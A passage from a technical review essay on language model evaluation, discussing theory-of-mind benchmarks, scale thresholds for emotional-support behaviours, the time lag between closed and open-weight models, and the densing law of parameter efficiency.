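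Chen and colleagues write that Mixtral doesn't outperform Mistral 7B, and they take this as a sign that theory of mind differs from ordinary problem solving. Their evidence is thin. When the models answered directly, Mixtral trailed by half a point in the English average shown here and led by almost seven points in Chinese. When they reasoned step by step, Mixtral fell six points behind in English, but such reasoning rarely helped any model on this benchmark.

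Some questions have two options and others four, so guessing would score between 25% and 50%, and the weaker open models may not be far above chance. On questions about beliefs, Mistral 7B and LLaMA-2 13B Chat both scored about 49% in English, compared with 83% for GPT-4. LLaMA-2 70B's near-perfect result on four simple false-belief stories and a few new ones is therefore a poor guide to how smaller open models handle beliefs in general.

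GPT-4 also scored far below its average on one group of questions, which test whether a model recognises that a character can't imitate something the character has never heard of. People got 93.3% of these right, while the two versions of GPT-4 got 26.7% and 3.3% in English. Chen and colleagues had as few as 20 questions for some abilities, so individual scores like these are imprecise, but the gap between GPT-4 and people is too large to dismiss.

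Many stories had several questions. When scoring required correct answers to all the questions about a story, every model's score fell by at least 20 points, while people's fell by 13.6. The models had evidently been getting some answers right without following the whole story.

### Right answers without the right beliefs

In *OmniToM*, Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in newer models, using 895 stories from the same benchmark. They had each model list what every character believed, including beliefs about other characters' beliefs, and compared its answers with a reference list. They also recorded how often the model answered the original questions correctly.

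Suppose Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model may correctly answer that Bob will look in the box. It may also wrongly write that Bob believes Alice thinks the ball is in the basket, even though Bob doesn't know about the move.

The list score below is an F1 score. It combines the share of a model's listed beliefs that match the reference with the share of reference beliefs that the model listed.

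| Model | Open or closed | Questions right (%) | Belief list (F1, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | closed | 80.7 | 61.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | closed | 77.3 | 55.8 |
| Mistral Large 123B | open | 73.5 | 53.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | open | 71.3 | 47.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | open | 71.1 | 56.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | open | 70.0 | 51.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | open | 63.3 | 42.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | open | 60.8 | 37.2 |
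| Gemma 3 27B | open | 54.0 | 58.0 |

Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Small 24B answered almost equally many questions correctly, but their scores on the belief lists differed by more than nine points. Gemma 3 27B came last on the questions but second on the lists. On the questions alone, it looked worse at theory of mind than models with 8 billion parameters.

The gap between open and closed models is smaller here than in the 2024 results. In a third exercise, the models classified beliefs that the researchers supplied, for example by whether a belief was true and who shared it. Mistral Large scored 84.7%, between GPT-5 (82.9%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (86.0%).

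The list scores depend on other models, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists and GPT-5 did the matching. Replacing GPT-5 with Llama 3.3 as the judge raised scores by 14 to 19 points. The order of the models changed little, so the rankings are more reliable than the percentages.

Even a correct list of beliefs wouldn't show that a model reasons as people do. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) distinguish whether a model gives the same answers as people from whether it reaches them by the same kind of computation. They compare this to the mirror test, in which an animal with a red dot on its forehead passes if it touches the dot after seeing its reflection. A robot programmed to raise its arm whenever it detects red would pass without recognising itself.

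They argue that most evidence for theory of mind in language models concerns the first question and most objections concern the second, so both sides can be right. They also warn that developers of closed models may train new versions on published test items. A later GPT model could then pass Ullman's stories without being any better at understanding beliefs. Open models offer some protection against this, because a copy downloaded before a test was published can't have been trained on it.

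Researchers can also examine the internal workings of open models. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) studied mainly Qwen2.5 14B and found a group of attention heads that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. The same pattern appeared when the outdated representation was a photograph instead of a belief, and in tasks that didn't use ordinary language. Qwen therefore seems to solve false-belief tasks partly with a general mechanism for detecting mismatches, though the researchers leave open whether it also has a mechanism specific to beliefs. GPT-4 may work the same way, but outsiders can't run this experiment on it.

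### Predicting the size at which a behaviour appears

If behaviours emerged at similar points in different model families, researchers should be able to predict where they will appear. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this with emotional support in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*. They recorded ten hypotheses before scoring the relevant data, but did not register them externally. Their main prediction was that advice restraint, which means not rushing to advise someone who wants to be heard, would improve sharply at a middle step in model size.

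They measured each step with Cliff's δ. Take one score from the larger model and one from the smaller at random. Then

δ = P(larger model scores higher) − P(smaller model scores higher)

A value of 0 means that neither model tends to score higher, and 1 means that the larger model always does. The researchers required at least 0.50.

| Family | Predicted step | δ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | mini to standard | 0.05 |
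| Qwen3.5 | 9B to 27B | 0.21 |
| Claude 4.5 | Haiku to Sonnet | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 | Flash-Lite to Flash | 0.11 |

Six of the ten hypotheses turned out to be false. One was that matching the user's emotional tone would improve gradually with model size. Huang and colleagues instead report sudden steps in all four families, including Qwen3.5, the only open-weight one, but their figures are inconsistent. They claim steps of at least 0.5 in every family, yet the same passage lists 0.37 for GPT-5.4 and 0.05 for Claude 4.5.

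Three behaviours were also predicted to appear in the same order in every model family: handling safety well, then restraint in giving advice, then matching emotional tone. Safety never improved in a large step, probably because even the smallest models had already learned it in tuning. In Gemini 2.5, matching emotional tone appeared before restraint, contrary to the prediction.

These results are less certain than a count of correct answers would be. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did most of the scoring, on conversations with a simulated user, and its scores agreed only moderately with ratings from people in real conversations. The smaller Qwen3.5 models also often showed the user their private reasoning, in 72% of cases at 4B, 43% at 9B and 28% at 27B. Some of the apparent improvement with size could come from this fault becoming rarer.

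A low score could also reflect a model's default behaviour rather than a lack of ability, as with GPT-4 on faux pas. GPT-5, for example, scored 2.4 points lower than GPT-4.1 on advice restraint, on a ten-point scale. When Huang and colleagues told it to reflect the user's feelings and not to advise unless asked, its score rose by 3.5 points, or by about 1.5 when scored by two other judge models.

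The varying order contrasts with the finding by Liu and colleagues that open models learn simple tasks, such as copying and forming plurals, in much the same order during pretraining. Behaviours like advice restraint depend more on what each developer rewards in tuning. Among Qwen models, emotional-support scores correlated more strongly with model generation (0.80) than with parameter count (0.57). Even within Qwen, a threshold found for such behaviour in one generation may not hold for the next.

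## How long open models take to match closed ones, and at what size

Release dates are evidence of how long abilities take to appear in open models, even when a closed model's size and training compute are secret. The delay is the time between a closed model reaching a score and the first open-weight model matching it. Open models took 14 to 16 months to match GPT-4's overall performance. By December 2026, the best open models were about three to six months behind on a broad index, though private tests tend to show longer delays.

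The number of parameters needed for a given score has also fallen quickly, except apparently for recalling facts.

### Dating the match with GPT-4

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The first version of GPT-4, released on 14 March 2023, scores 126. The calculation then has two steps:

1. Find the first open model whose score is not significantly lower than 126. This is DeepSeek-V2, with 125.
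2. Subtract the release dates, which gives about 14 months.

A stricter rule would require the open model to score higher than GPT-4. Llama 3.1 405B did so on 23 July 2024 with a score of 128, a little over 16 months after GPT-4. An earlier Epoch report, described by TIME in 2024, also found that this model took about 16 months to match GPT-4.

These figures make the date of the match look more certain than it is. GPT-4's score has an uncertainty range of about 122 to 134, at roughly the 90% level, and OpenAI's June 2023 version of the model scores only 122.

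The models that reached GPT-4's level used very different amounts of training compute. The figure for GPT-4 is an outside estimate by Epoch AI.

| Model | Release | ECI score | Training compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.0 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Qwen2 72B | June 2024 | 125.5 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1 70B | July 2024 | 125.7 | 7.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 128.1 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |

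Qwen2 72B scored within a point of GPT-4 with about a seventh of GPT-4's estimated compute, while Llama 3.1 405B used nearly twice as much as GPT-4. If the estimate is roughly right, the compute threshold for this level of performance differs between model families.

### Looking forward and looking back

The GPT-4 calculation looks forward, from a closed model to the first open model that matches it. Most published estimates look back instead, because nobody yet knows when open models will match the newest closed ones. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, gives the formula as

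gap = D − T

where D is the open model's release date and T is the earliest date on which any closed model had reached the same score.

The two directions can give very different answers for the same model. Raschka (2026) looks back in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* and puts Llama 3.1 405B 71 days behind at release. Counting back 71 days gives 13 May 2024, the day OpenAI released GPT-4o. So Llama 3.1 405B arrived 16 months after GPT-4 but only 10 weeks after the first closed model to reach its score on the index Raschka used.

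Measuring the lag by looking back also leaves out any lead that open models have yet to close. In June 2026, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on one index, 3.4 months after GPT-5.4 reached that level. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5, was already at 60, and the 3.4 months don't include the time open models would need to reach that score.

### How the estimates changed from 2024 to 2026

In 2024, Epoch's researchers put the best open models about a year behind. Their later estimates are shorter:

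| Date of estimate | What it covers | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Selected benchmarks | About 12 months |
| October 2025 | ECI, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months |
| May 2026 | ECI, January to May 2026 | 4 months |

Part of the fall from 12 months to 3.5 must come from the change of method, because the October 2025 figure also covers 2023 and most of 2024. The fall therefore doesn't show that open models caught up by that much in a year. The 3.5-month figure is an average over many score levels, some of which open models matched much faster than they matched GPT-4. For a while in 2024, Epoch AI rated Llama 3.1 405B level with the best closed model.

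The rise from 3.5 to 4 months is too small to show that the gap widened, since the 90% confidence interval for the earlier figure runs from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The rule for counting a match makes a bigger difference. For the 2026 estimate, the researchers repeatedly resampled the benchmark results and counted an open model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. Requiring a higher score instead would raise the delay from 4 months to 6.

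Delays also vary by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a delay of about 7 months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found that the best open model for cybersecurity, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the scores that the best closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models are about 4.4 months behind closed ones in the length of tasks they can complete. It uses data from the evaluation group METR on the longest tasks that models complete about half the time. This length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month delay means they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can (2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74).

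The most recent figures are Raschka's, for 3 December 2026. They use the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale.

| Model | Score | Days since a closed model first reached that score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) | 368 | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open, Moonshot AI) | 337 | 93 |
| Ergo (open, Amazon) | 323 | 177 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind closed models when Moonshot AI released its weights on 4 November. The gap grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. The leading open model families include Kimi, Ergo, DeepSeek and Z.ai's GLM.

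Open models that match the frontier this quickly are very large. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, 16 times as many as GPT-3 175B. Smaller models take longer. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

### Public and private tests

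An index averages over many tests, so it can hide when models gain a particular ability. *How far behind are open models?* measures delays on 17 separate benchmarks. It sets score thresholds for each benchmark, usually 5 points apart, and records when a closed model and an open model first crossed each one. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds when it came out on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 crossed some of the same ones on 20 January 2025, about 4.3 months later.

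By this method, open models in 2026 were 4 to 6 months behind closed ones on public benchmarks, but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't easily see. The most likely reason is that open developers trained more heavily for the public tests or didn't fully remove the test questions from their training data.

Some of the difference could come from how the tests were run. Evaluators often use outside hosting companies to run open models on private tests, and faulty hosting can lower the scores. Developers of closed models may also have had some access to two of the private benchmarks, FrontierMath and ARC-AGI, which would exaggerate their models' lead.

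The data for MMLU and GSM8K, the tests behind many of the emergence claims, are among the weakest in this analysis. Most of the scores come from the models' developers, who used different numbers of solved examples in the prompt.

An open model that matches a closed model's benchmark score may also still be less useful in practice. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, despite the attention it received in January 2025. They consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that people pay developers of closed models for.

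### The densing law

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured how quickly the number of parameters needed for a given score falls. They define a model's capability density as

ρ = N_ref / N

where N is the model's number of parameters and N_ref is the number a reference model would need for the same score. A 4B model that does as well as a 12B reference model has a density of 3.

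To estimate N_ref, the researchers trained six small models, with 5 million to 800 million parameters, and fitted a curve for how loss on test answers fell as model size and training tokens increased. Most of these models scored no better than chance, so the researchers used larger, well-trained models to fit an S-shaped curve relating loss to score.

They then calculated the density of 29 open base models released since LLaMA. The highest density at any given time followed

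ln(ρ_max) = At + B

where t is the number of days since LLaMA's release and A is about 0.0073. The maximum density therefore doubles every ln(2)/0.0073 ≈ 95 days. According to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, the version published in 2025 covers 51 models and gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months.

If the smallest model that can reach a certain score has N₀ parameters today, the law predicts that after t days the smallest will have

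N(t) = N₀ · e^(−At)

For a threshold that starts at 13B parameters, this gives:

| Time | Threshold if density doubles every 95 days | Threshold if it doubles every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 13B | 13B |
| 6 months | 3.4B | 4.0B |
| 1 year | 0.9B | 1.2B |
| 2 years | 0.06B | 0.11B |

The law can work fairly well over short periods. MiniCPM 2.4B matched Mistral 7B about four months later with roughly 35% of the parameters, close to the 40% the law predicts. The two-year prediction is much harder to believe, because a model smaller than the smallest GPT-3 would have to do what once took 13 billion parameters.

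RedMonk (2026) reports that an 8B Granite model from May 2026 scored 93% on GSM8K, compared with about 15% for LLaMA-2 7B.

The compute threshold may not fall as fast as the parameter threshold. Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the gain in density to more and better training data. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times as many as it used for LLaMA. Llama 3.1 8B scores about 118 on the ECI and LLaMA-2 70B about 113, though the scores come from different editions of the index. Llama 3.1 8B has about a ninth of the parameters but used about 50% more training compute.

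Some of the measured gain may also come from training on the test task. Xiao and colleagues excluded instruction-tuned models for this reason, but they acknowledge that many base models were also pretrained on such data. Density might have grown more slowly if every model had been trained equally on the test task, as in the experiments by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues.

### Facts need more parameters than reasoning

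The densing law doesn't seem to hold for factual recall. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested 100 open-weight models, released between September 2023 and June 2026, on how many facts they could recall. It fitted

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ log₁₀(N) + β₂ · months

where N is the number of parameters and "months" is the release date. β₁ was 0.149, so a model with ten times as many parameters scored about 15 percentage points higher.

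If effective size doubled every 3.5 months, a model of fixed size should gain 0.149 × log₁₀(2)/3.5, or about 1.3 points a month. The measured gain was 0.13 points a month, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Newer models recalled about as many facts as older ones of the same size.

This result limits the scope of the densing law, though the paper overstates it as a falsification. Xiao and colleagues fitted the law to tests of general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and the newer paper accepts that density has risen on reasoning benchmarks. The number of parameters needed to solve mathematics problems can fall quickly while the number needed to recall obscure facts hardly changes. This fits the contrast Zhang and colleagues found between hard mathematics and MMLU-Pro.

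### What a matching score can hide

An open model may match a closed one partly because its developer trained it on the closed model's outputs. In that case, the delay measures how quickly developers can copy an ability, and is weak evidence of whether the open model would have gained the ability from ordinary pretraining at the same scale.

Release dates can also make the delay look shorter or longer than the real difference in capability. Closed developers don't always release their strongest models, so they may have had an ability months before the public record shows it. Epoch AI gives this as one reason its estimate may be too low.

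The dates also don't show how abruptly an ability appeared. Between July 2023 and July 2024, the ECI score of Meta's largest open model rose from 113 to 128, but Meta changed the model's size, training data and tuning over the same period. The same two scores would result whether the ability to solve a particular kind of problem grew steadily with scale or appeared suddenly.
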